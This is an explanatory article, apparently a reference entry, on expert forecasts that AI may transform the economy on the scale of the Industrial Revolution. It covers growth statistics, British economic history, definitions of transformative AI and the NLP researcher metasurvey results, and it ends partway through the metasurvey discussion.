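# Expert forecasts of an AI-driven economic transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

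## What these forecasts claim and who makes them

Since the 2010s, researchers have asked experts whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The experts include people who build AI systems, economists who study growth, and forecasters with a measured record of good predictions. Some tick a box next to a statement, some give a probability for a certain year or a growth rate for 2050, and some only sign an open letter.

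The best-known current forecast is a letter from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release on July 13. They wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years, and that this "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution", and do so in far less time. Two days later the letter had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, expects that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution", and ten times faster, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

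Hassabis's forecast includes two numbers, but it is hard to say what would make it correct because it is unclear what quantity "ten times" refers to.

### Why people want to know

These forecasts matter for interest rates. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told a conference in November 2026 that wider use of AI has "important implications for monetary policy" (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). Rugaber (2026) lays out the reasoning in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*: a more efficient economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, so the Fed could lower rates. But many of Warsh's colleagues blame data center construction for current inflation. A central bank will set rates too low if it counts on the boom too early, and may hold back growth unnecessarily if it dismisses the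 boom.

Government budgets also depend on whether these forecasts are right. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, projects an ordinary growth rate of 1.8 percent a year for 2027 and 2028 and lists the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting it (CBO, 2026). If the letter's scenario came true, the deficit projections based on that growth rate would be badly wrong. The White House raises a larger stake in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is that AI might lead some countries to pull away from the rest of the world, as the countries that industrialized early did.

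Firms and investors have already put a lot of money into AI. Warsh described a scenario in which the returns on that investment disappoint, share prices fall and unemployment rises.

AI researchers also collect these forecasts to learn what their colleagues believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that people in a field act on what they think their colleagues think. A young researcher may drop a topic, for example, after wrongly assuming that reviewers will not value it. The team therefore asked colleagues whether they agreed with a set of statements, including that automation "could plausibly" bring change on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century.

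### Four claims that sound alike

"Could plausibly" is a claim about what is possible, as are the letter's "may" and "could". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio calling a drastic transformation "highly plausible", which is a slightly stronger claim of the same kind. Someone who gives the event a 5 percent chance can honestly sign a statement that it is possible, and that statement won't have been wrong if the economy of 2036 looks much like today's.

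The statement's wording is a large part of why so many people agreed to it. Axios observed that the organizers kept the text short and vague. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed it, although he estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by only 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. He may have changed his mind since, but he did not need to, because someone with a small central estimate can still agree that a transformation "could" happen.

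John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought the letter's "could" was far too weak to justify the "must act" that follows it, and was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Anton Korinek, one of the letter's organizers, answers in effect that waiting for certainty means acting too late. The letter gives no probability for the transformation, and the two disagree about how high that probability must be before a government acts.

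A claim that the change is *likely* needs a number, or at least a commitment to "more likely than not". Even then, one outcome shows little about whether the forecast was good. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen, because about 30 percent of events with that forecast shouldn't happen. Researchers can only grade probabilities across many forecasts, by checking whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. An industrial-scale transformation (economic and social change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's) gives them only one case.

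The letter's ten-year forecast is about how powerful AI systems will become. For the economic change, the signatories give only a "vastly shorter time frame" than that of the Industrial Revolution, which could mean fifteen years or fifty. Whether the change will happen is a separate question from when. A person can be sure that it will happen but have no idea when, or doubt that it will happen but think it would come within twenty years if it did.

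The last claim is that the change will show in a particular statistic, but the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is imprecise. Many writers define transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that it remains unclear what "comparable" would mean, and they sort technological change by its breadth and its extremity. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but left most of life unchanged. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads to most industries and prompts further inventions. Yet on their reading, even electricity did not change the trend in long-run measures of human welfare as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could therefore have as enormous an effect as electricity, and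 a forecast of industrial-scale transformation would still be wrong.

The measures can also diverge. In one of Warsh's paths, growth is above its long-run average while unemployment is too high. In that world, someone who forecast a transformation of growth or of work would be on the way to being right, but a forecast of broadly shared income gains might fail.

### From machines to the economy

AI's effect on economic growth depends on what machines can do, what firms and people adopt, and what then happens to output and jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue that any forecast of these effects is a joint forecast of AI's capabilities and their spread, and that public debate tends to conflate the two with each other and with the question of what governments should do.

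Surveys try to separate capability from adoption through their instructions to respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about single tasks and defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to. For the broader question of when machines could outdo workers at everything, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Karger and colleagues also told their forecasters that the AI scenarios described only capabilities, but they required a machine to do the job as cheaply and as reliably as people do it today, which brings the capability closer to the market.

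The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, expects adoption to be the obstacle to an AI-driven transformation. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) describes the task force's November 2026 hearing, where he contrasted technology and media, which change fast, with health care, education and housing, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". Those three sectors are among the largest items in American household budgets, so on this view growth might stagnate even if AI is as capable as its makers hope.

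At the same hearing, the head of Providence, a large hospital system, said that software that transcribes appointments saves some of its doctors two to four hours a day. This is a partial counterexample to Andreessen's argument, because it shows that a heavily regulated industry can adopt AI willingly. But a hospital can use this software without any change to the rules about who may diagnose or prescribe, which are closer to what Andreessen had in mind.

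For these forecasts to come true, AI adoption must also raise output across the whole economy. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told the Fed that AI had made the company's engineers five times as productive. Even if every software firm saw the same improvement, the direct gain to national output would be limited by software engineering's share of the economy. Gains can also take years to appear. The White House economists trace many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, and recall the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This delay, usually called diffusion lag, makes early evidence hard to interpret, because investment in AI, its test scores and its number of users can all rise for years before anyone can tell whether it is raising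 output across the economy.

Employment can rise or fall when AI increases output. If AI lets one person do the work of two, a firm may keep half its staff, or its prices may fall and customers may buy so much more that it needs extra people. For employment to grow this way, productivity must really improve, the savings must reach customers, and demand must grow faster than the labor needed per unit shrinks. Forecasters who agree about AI's capabilities and adoption can therefore still disagree about its effect on jobs.

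### Who the forecasters are

Surveys have asked machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, about the first link more often than any other group. Grace and colleagues argue that these researchers are worth listening to because they know the technology and have watched it progress. But they also caution that the researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI's path. Researchers don't learn from training a neural network, for example, how long a hospital takes to change its routines.

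Language-technology researchers work on software that handles human language, the field behind today's chatbots. Michael and colleagues aimed their survey at anyone who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. This criterion selects active researchers, who are familiar with language models but not necessarily with labor markets.

Economists, by contrast, know how long steam and electricity took to change the economy, but they have to rely on others for a picture of what AI will be able to do. Two economists using the same economic model will get very different forecasts if one imagines AI as a better search engine and the other as a tireless colleague. Karger and colleagues consider economists the best placed to quantify growth and employment, and recruited some who study AI, some who study growth and technology more broadly, and a few who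 are famous.

Staff at AI companies may see systems before the public does, a large advantage when the technology changes quickly, but they also tend to have a financial interest in its success. Some of the economists now work at these companies too. Korinek is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and the letter's signatories include the chief economists of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Chad Jones, a Stanford growth economist and task force member who is also on leave at Anthropic, attended the Fed's hearing but did not speak because the company was preparing to go public. A financial interest is a reason to ask for the argument behind a forecast, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

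Policy researchers, mostly from think tanks, follow regulation and politics, so they should know most about what could speed or slow adoption.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Most of those Karger and colleagues recruited had finished a year in the top 2 percent of a contest run by a US intelligence research agency, and superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years. They are good at handling probabilities but need no special knowledge of AI or economics. However, they earned their record on geopolitical questions that were resolved soon enough to score, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the economy 25 years ahead.

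### The measures and the statistics

*GDP growth and doubling time.* Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and "real" GDP leaves out price changes. At a growth rate *g*, real GDP doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage. CBO (2026) projects that potential GDP, the output the economy can sustain, will grow by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036, and at that pace it doubles in 39 years. At 30 percent a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", it doubles in about two years and eight months.

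Some forecasts give a level of GDP instead of a growth rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would make world GDP 7 percent higher after ten years, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Investment also counts as output, so a new data center adds to GDP during construction, whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive.

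*Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labor and capital. If a bakery with the same bakers and the same ovens turns out 3 percent more bread, its total factor productivity has risen by 3 percent. For a whole economy, economists work it out as what remains after they subtract the contributions of labor and capital:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

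In an example with invented but reasonable numbers, output grows by 2.1 percent, capital by 3 percent and labor by 0.3 percent, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labor for 0.2, which leaves 0.9 for productivity. This remainder is the usual measure of technical progress, and lasting gains from AI should eventually appear in it.

*Labor force participation* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the United States it was 62.5 percent in 2025, and CBO expects it to fall somewhat. Workers who lose their jobs to automation still count as participating while they look for new ones, so automation could cause a good deal of unemployment before the rate fell.

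*Medians and percentiles.* If five forecasters expect growth of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 20 percent, the median is the middle answer, 2.5 percent. The average is 5.8 percent, and 4 points of that come from the highest forecast alone, which is why survey researchers prefer medians. Percentiles describe how unsure a single person is. A forecaster whose 10th percentile is 1 percent and whose 90th is 6 percent sees a one in ten chance that growth will be below 1 percent and a one in ten chance that it will exceed 6 percent. A wide range like this is different from disagreement among forecasters, who may each be quite certain and still give answers that are far apart.

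Forecast dates also come with probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. A researcher might answer 10 percent by 2032, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2110. A headline reading "AI by 2050" would omit that this hypothetical researcher thinks a later date is just as likely as an earlier one.

A *conditional forecast* assumes that a stated scenario comes true. Suppose an economist gives a 10 percent chance to a world in which AI outdoes people at most work, and expects growth of 6 percent there and 2 percent otherwise. The overall expectation is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 percent, which looks like ordinary growth. Anyone who saw only that figure would miss that the economist takes a tripling of growth seriously. Warsh's three paths are looser, since he called them illustrative scenarios, not forecasts. A conditional forecast commits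 its author to a number, but nobody can check that number if the scenario never happens.

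## What the Industrial Revolution changed, and how to measure a new change against it

Forecasts of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution use its economic growth as a benchmark, and economic historians have been lowering their estimates of that growth since the 1980s. The older estimates, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed British output surging in the early nineteenth century. In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley recalculated industrial production and found that it had grown about a third more slowly around 1800 than historians thought. Industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century had been nearly twice what earlier work assumed, so growth started from a higher base. Harley and Nicholas Crafts extended the revision to the whole economy in 1992. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published yearly estimates going back to 1270, which put growth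 in the first three decades of the nineteenth century slightly lower still.

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.19 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, compared with 1.3 percent in the old figures.

### How fast Britain grew

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts British GDP growth at 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7 percent from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4 percent from 1831 to 1873. But the population was also growing fast. Additional labor accounts for nearly half of the 1.7 percent, and productivity for only 0.3 percentage points.

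Growth per person is a better guide to what changed. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight trends to Broadberry's data:

| Period | Growth of GDP per person, percent a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | about 2,300 years |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 257 years |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 68 years |

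The top row leaves out a one-time jump of about a third after the Black Death, which killed nearly half the population. Crafts and Mills picked the break dates by eye, guided by Broadberry's narrative, so the exact years deserve little weight.

The row for 1663 to 1707 is unusual because income per person grew almost as fast as it did under Queen Victoria, even though no factory yet had a steam engine. That growth faded, while the growth that began after 1822 has continued, with interruptions, to the present. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat this persistence as what distinguishes the Industrial Revolution from earlier bursts of prosperity. Growth of one percent a year is slow by modern standards, but over two centuries it multiplies income about sevenfold.

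Gregory Clark disputes the early rows. He works from wages and other incomes instead of output, and finds that English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than they had been 400 years earlier.

World figures for the same centuries are rougher. By the usual estimates, world income per head is now more than ten times its level in 1820. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world GDP from 2000 BCE onward, and the line turns sharply upward at the Industrial Revolution even on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate would appear as a straight line.

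### Who gained, and what work they did

During the Industrial Revolution, British workers' output grew faster than their pay for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning what a wage will buy, rose by 12 percent. The real wage did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845, about when the pause was ending.

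In Allen's explanation, the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose from about 20 percent of national income to more than 40 percent. Capitalists saved and invested much of this profit. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then rose along with productivity.

Clark argues that workers' incomes grew faster than output. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages lagged but doubts that employers profited from the gap. Crafts measures wages both by what they buy for workers and by what they cost employers relative to the prices of the goods those employers sell. If food and rent become more expensive relative to cloth and iron, workers' purchasing power can stagnate while employers' real wage costs keep up with productivity. On Crafts's figures, this is roughly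 what happened, and labor's share of national income changed little. The British precedent for expecting AI to enrich the owners of capital at workers' expense is therefore disputed. The precedent for a long delay before living standards improve is firmer, since Allen and Crafts agree on it.

Lagging wages alone can't show that AI is transforming the economy. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that the average real wage in Britain and the United States was flat again after 1970, while output per worker kept growing.

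At first, the kind of work people did changed more than their wages. Deane and Cole's census figures put 36 percent of the British workforce in agriculture in 1801 and about 9 percent in 1901. Allen points out that even the 1801 share was low compared with the poor countries that development economists studied in the 1950s, where farming employed 75 to 80 percent. Much of Britain's move out of farming had happened before the factories came. Most people who left farming found other work. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarizes research by Crafts, describes past industrial revolutions as changing the kinds of jobs people did without a massive fall in total employment.

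### The slow arrival of steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830, steam and waterwheels each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830, and 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850, when the railways came. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, roughly a hundred years after the patent. Information technology added more than steam did at its peak in the United States between 1974 and 1990, the period when Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

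The early steam engines were expensive to run. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine could do with 5. Steam power cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. Until then, water power was often the sensible choice, and farms and most services had hardly any use for steam.

Electricity spread faster, but its early progress was just as unimpressive. Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, yet by 1900 electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Their share passed half around 1919. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after electric motors were first used in a factory.

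The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the cost of scrapping usable factories. A steam-powered plant had one big engine that turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the old shaft. The large savings came only when each machine had its own motor (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Without the heavy shafts, the building could be light and on one floor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a fault in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. These changes required a new factory, and few owners would build one while the old one still worked.

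When they did, in the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing began to grow much faster. Its growth rose from less than 1 percent a year over about three decades to more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, and sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

These delays affect how to grade a forecast with a deadline. Suppose someone had predicted in 1770 that steam would transform the British economy within fifty years. A judge looking at the growth figures in 1820 would have been right that the forecast missed its deadline, but wrong to conclude that steam would not transform the economy.

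### Three yardsticks for today's economy

The growth rate during the Industrial Revolution is useless as a yardstick because rich countries have since grown much faster. British total factor productivity grew by 2.44 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, about thirteen times as fast as in 1801 to 1830, according to Crafts's 2019 figures. Yet those years are not generally considered a second Industrial Revolution. A usable yardstick has to compare a change with what came before it. The examples below assume that without transformative AI, output per person in a rich country would grow by 1.5 percent a year. This is a little below CBO's 1.8 percent for the whole US economy, which includes growth from a rising population.

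*The growth ratio* divides the growth rate after the change by the rate before it. To repeat the Industrial Revolution, today's growth would have to rise in the same proportion:

growth needed = today's growth × (British growth after ÷ British growth before)

Growth "after" is the 1.03 percent a year that Crafts and Mills find from 1822. The trouble is in choosing the "before".

| British growth before | Ratio | Growth per person needed today | Time to double |
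|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 percent (1707–1822) | 3.8 | 5.7 percent a year | 12 years |
| 0.2 percent (average of 1270–1770) | 5.2 | 7.7 percent a year | 9 years |
| 0.03 percent (before 1663) | 34 | 51 percent a year | 20 months |

So the claim that AI will repeat the acceleration of the Industrial Revolution can mean growth of 6 percent or of 50 percent. It implies explosive growth only if the Industrial Revolution counts as the end of medieval stagnation. That reading is defensible, since the slow growth of the eighteenth century may have been the start of the same transition. But the result is fragile because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Crafts and Mills's margin of error for growth before 1663 runs from 0.00 to 0.06 percent. At the upper end, the ratio of later to earlier growth falls to 17, which means growth of 26 percent today. At the lower end, the ratio is infinite.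 Forecasts would be clearer if they gave the expected growth rate directly.

Comparing growth rates by their difference rather than their ratio gives yet another answer. British growth after 1822 was 0.76 percentage points higher than in the preceding century, and the same increase today would take growth from 1.5 to about 2.3 percent. Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of about 0.7 extra points a year for a decade comes close to that. Few people would call it a forecast of another Industrial Revolution, so most who make the comparison evidently have the ratio in mind, though they rarely say so.

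*The rise in income* measures how much richer people became in total. Allen's figures imply that British output per worker grew about 2.8-fold between 1780 and 1900 (1.46 × 1.90). A rich country growing at 1.5 percent a year would match that in about 69 years without AI, so a forecast using this yardstick needs a deadline to be testable. A 2.8-fold rise within twenty years would take growth of a little over 5 percent a year, and within ten years nearly 11 percent. If the target is instead the more than tenfold rise in world income since 1820, reaching it even in twenty years would take about 12 percent a year. Wages are a better measure than output for living standards. The choice matters because in 1840, sixty years into the British record, a forecast about wages would have looked like a failure even though output was well on its way to the 2.8-fold rise.

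*The change in work* measures how many people end up doing a different kind of job. Agriculture's share of British employment fell by about 27 percentage points between 1801 and 1901. The same shift in the United States today would involve about 43 million of the roughly 160 million people in work. If anything, this understates the British change, because a weaver who left a cottage loom for a cotton mill was still classed as working in "industry".

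This shift could be repeated without extraordinary growth. Suppose that AI takes over the work of 27 percent of employees within twenty years and produces exactly what they did. If all of them find new jobs and are as productive as before, output ends up 27 percent higher. That adds about 1.2 points a year, for total growth of 2.7 percent. If they are half as productive in their new jobs, the addition is about 0.6 points. If none of them finds work, output doesn't rise at all. This calculation leaves out the cost of the machines and any further gains they bring, but it shows that a change could match the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work without raising growth.

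The speed of a shift in employment also matters. Over a century, much of the shift can happen between generations, as farm workers' children take other jobs. If it took twenty years, many workers would have to change jobs in the middle of their careers.

### Definitions built on the comparison

The common definition of transformative AI rests on this comparison. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know which AI developments would matter most. Karnofsky admitted that a transition "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution leaves a great deal to judgment, and added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

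- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance or weapons technology.

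Two of these repeat the phrase "such a transition" and its original vagueness. Only the jobs test does not depend on that phrase. It tests what AI can do, not whether it has been adopted, so AI could pass it while all three historical measures still showed no change. Karnofsky thought that AI which met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the broad one, but he did not claim that either implied the other.

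Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, later complained that most people took the phrase to mean something much smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he blames popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". An IMF (2025) magazine article recently suggested that AI may be bringing a fourth one as groundbreaking as the earlier three. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The first Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the second and third did, and more than the Black Death or the world wars. A fourth revolution the size of the third would therefore fall well short of the first.

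Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10 percent chance to transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser adds that it did not necessarily expect the full impact by then, only that the impact might be more or less locked in. This makes the forecast harder to grade, because GDP figures for 2036 can't show whether an impact is locked in.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to resolve the confusion by defining three levels of change. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning that people could not undo it even with the will and the resources.

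*Narrowly transformative AI* changes one area of life, such as warfare or education. *Transformative AI* changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a rise in productivity across the economy would be a sign of it. *Radically transformative AI* does all this and also either radically changes the measures of human progress and well-being or reverses trends that people thought irreversible. Only this highest level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

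Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for a change on the scale of electricity, while Karnofsky uses it for the larger change they call radical. Two experts can therefore agree that transformative AI is coming but expect changes a whole level apart. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also don't give a number for a "radical" change in the measures, so the growth ratio's problem of choosing a baseline remains. A repeat of Britain's employment shift with growth under 3 percent would probably fall at their middle level.

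### Whether the comparison holds

The yardsticks above come from one country in roughly one century, so they can't show how much such transitions vary. Britain was also unusual in already being rich, with wages among the highest in Europe and Asia and relatively few people working in farming. Karnofsky adds a second case, the agricultural revolution. Two such events have occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. That is a fair reply to the claim that a transformation is impossible, but it helps little in estimating how fast one would go, because the agricultural revolution mostly happened before anyone kept records.

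Technology was also only one of the causes. Income per person grew quickly in the late seventeenth century without steam, and steam did little for productivity until the Industrial Revolution was largely over. Historians who doubt Allen's account of the wage pause point to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause is no guide to the effects of AI. Allen replies that a simple model of technology and saving reproduces the whole pattern without any of these factors. David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity surge of the 1920s to electricity. The end of mass immigration from Europe had raised American industrial wages by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

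Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that no single technology clearly caused a change of this size, but they reply that AI may not be a single technology either, since the same underlying methods produce language systems, machine vision and robots. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, instead suggests that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the invention of a new method of invention, which raised the rate of technical progress in the long run but did little for productivity at first. AI that speeds up research could do the same. This is the most convincing version of the analogy because it is consistent with the finding that steam contributed so little. But it also implies that growth will be modest at first, so a forecaster who relies on it has to allow for a long wait or explain why AI would have its effect sooner.

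AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it could have an effect like electricity's in much less time. Crafts found in the steam study that information technology had already shown up in productivity figures sooner than steam or electricity did. But factory owners in 1900 could easily buy electric motors, and everything they had built around the steam engine still held them back. A company today has equivalents in its departments, contracts and habits.

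Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that the best historical analogy for AI depends on what AI turns out to do. It could be another general-purpose technology, and these usually transform economies very gradually. If it eventually replaces human labor in most domains, the closest precedents are the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. Steam and electricity never replaced labor that widely, so their slow start is limited evidence about the case the boldest forecasters have in mind.

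## Asking experts directly whether AI will match the Industrial Revolution

Two surveys have asked experts directly about AI and the Industrial Revolution. In May and June 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether they agreed with a statement comparing the two, and 73 percent did. In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a wider group of experts how likely AI was to have an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's by 2040, and their average answer was 32 percent. The questions were so different that the same people could have given both answers, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that experts became less confident.

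### What the language researchers agreed to

The metasurvey's full statement reads: "In this century, labor automation caused by advances in AI/ML could plausibly lead ..." (ML is machine learning).

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted everyone to take a side, and they asked people who thought "it depends" to say which way they leaned. The 73 percent therefore includes both firm believers and people who only just leaned toward agreement. Anyone who still couldn't choose could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. The percentages exclude these people, who made up less than a fifth of respondents on every statement.

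"Economic restructuring" best fits a change in the kind of work people do, and the statement doesn't mention growth or income. In 2022, AI had 78 years left to match Britain's 27-point shift out of farming, which it could do without unusual growth. But someone who expected AI to transform the economy mainly through scientific discoveries might have disagreed with the statement, because it gives the automation of labor as the cause.

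### How much weight the 73 percent can bear

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published enough in the field's main venues to count, out of about 6,323 who were eligible. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points either way, which gives a range of 68 to 78 percent. The true margin is a little wider because some of the 327 took no side on this statement.

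The respondents were not a random sample, though. About 95 percent of eligible researchers didn't respond, and 37 percent of those who did had heard about the survey on Twitter. If only half of the nonrespondents would have agreed, the figure for the whole field would be 51 percent. There is no particular reason to think the nonrespondents were that different, but the margin of error doesn't rule it out.

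Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. Asia and the Pacific had 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members. Correcting for the excess of Americans could lower the 73 percent agreement, but a majority would still agree. Even if every American respondent agreed, about 36 percent of the others must have agreed too, so reducing Americans to 35 percent of the sample would leave overall agreement at 58 percent. A more realistic gap of 30 points, the difference between Americans and Europeans on whether language models can understand language, would lower it to about 66 percent. Michael and colleagues decided against corrections like this because they had so few respondents from Asia that giving them more weight would mostly have amplified noise, and those few were probably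 unusual among Asian researchers.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Michael and colleagues concede that readers could take "plausibly" to mean merely possible or to mean likely, and that the difference is great for a claim of this size. Another answer in the survey suggests that "possible" was the more common reading. 36 percent of respondents agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but well over half of that group (23 percent of all respondents) also expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall. Holding both views would be strange if "plausible" meant "likely", unless they thought the benefits would outweigh even a nuclear-scale disaster. If respondents read the word the same way in both statements, many of the 73 percent agreed only that a second Industrial Revolution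 was a real possibility.

The paper's heading for this result, "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", makes the claim stronger by adding "soon", a word respondents never saw. A researcher who expected the change in 2095 should have agreed with the statement but would have objected to the heading. A chart elsewhere in the paper is labeled "Revolutionary change is plausible", which is much closer to what respondents endorsed.

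Respondents also had little time to think about the question. The survey was meant to take about twenty minutes, and it asked them to judge 32 statements and predict how other people would answer each one. Michael and colleagues suspect that some people replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as "will AI make things very weird and different pretty soon?" Few language researchers have a figure for British growth after 1822 in mind, so they could easily have taken "the Industrial Revolution" to mean "something enormous". Others may have agreed to signal which camp they belonged to.

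### What they expected others to think

The survey is called a metasurvey because it also asked for metapredictions, or forecasts of other people's answers. For each statement, respondents guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. Using the midpoint of each range, the average guess for the Industrial Revolution statement was 57 percent, 16 points below the share who actually agreed.

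Nine of the 32 statements had agreement of 72 percent or more, and respondents underestimated agreement with all nine, by between 14 and 29 points. The 16-point gap is near the low end of that range, so it isn't good evidence that researchers were more convinced of a coming revolution than they admitted. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, as Michael and colleagues point out, and no guess could count as more than 90 percent.

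There is also a theory that an answer is more likely to be true if it turns out more popular than people predicted. For example, many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. The minority who know it is Harrisburg expect most people to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg then gets more votes than people predicted, even if it doesn't win. Michael and colleagues mention this method but don't rely on it, because its record in forecasting is mixed. It works when a well-informed minority knows the answer, but in 2022 nobody knew what automation would do to the economy by 2100.

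### A revolution without AGI

The neighboring answers show what kind of AI the respondents had in mind:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Automation could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
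| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

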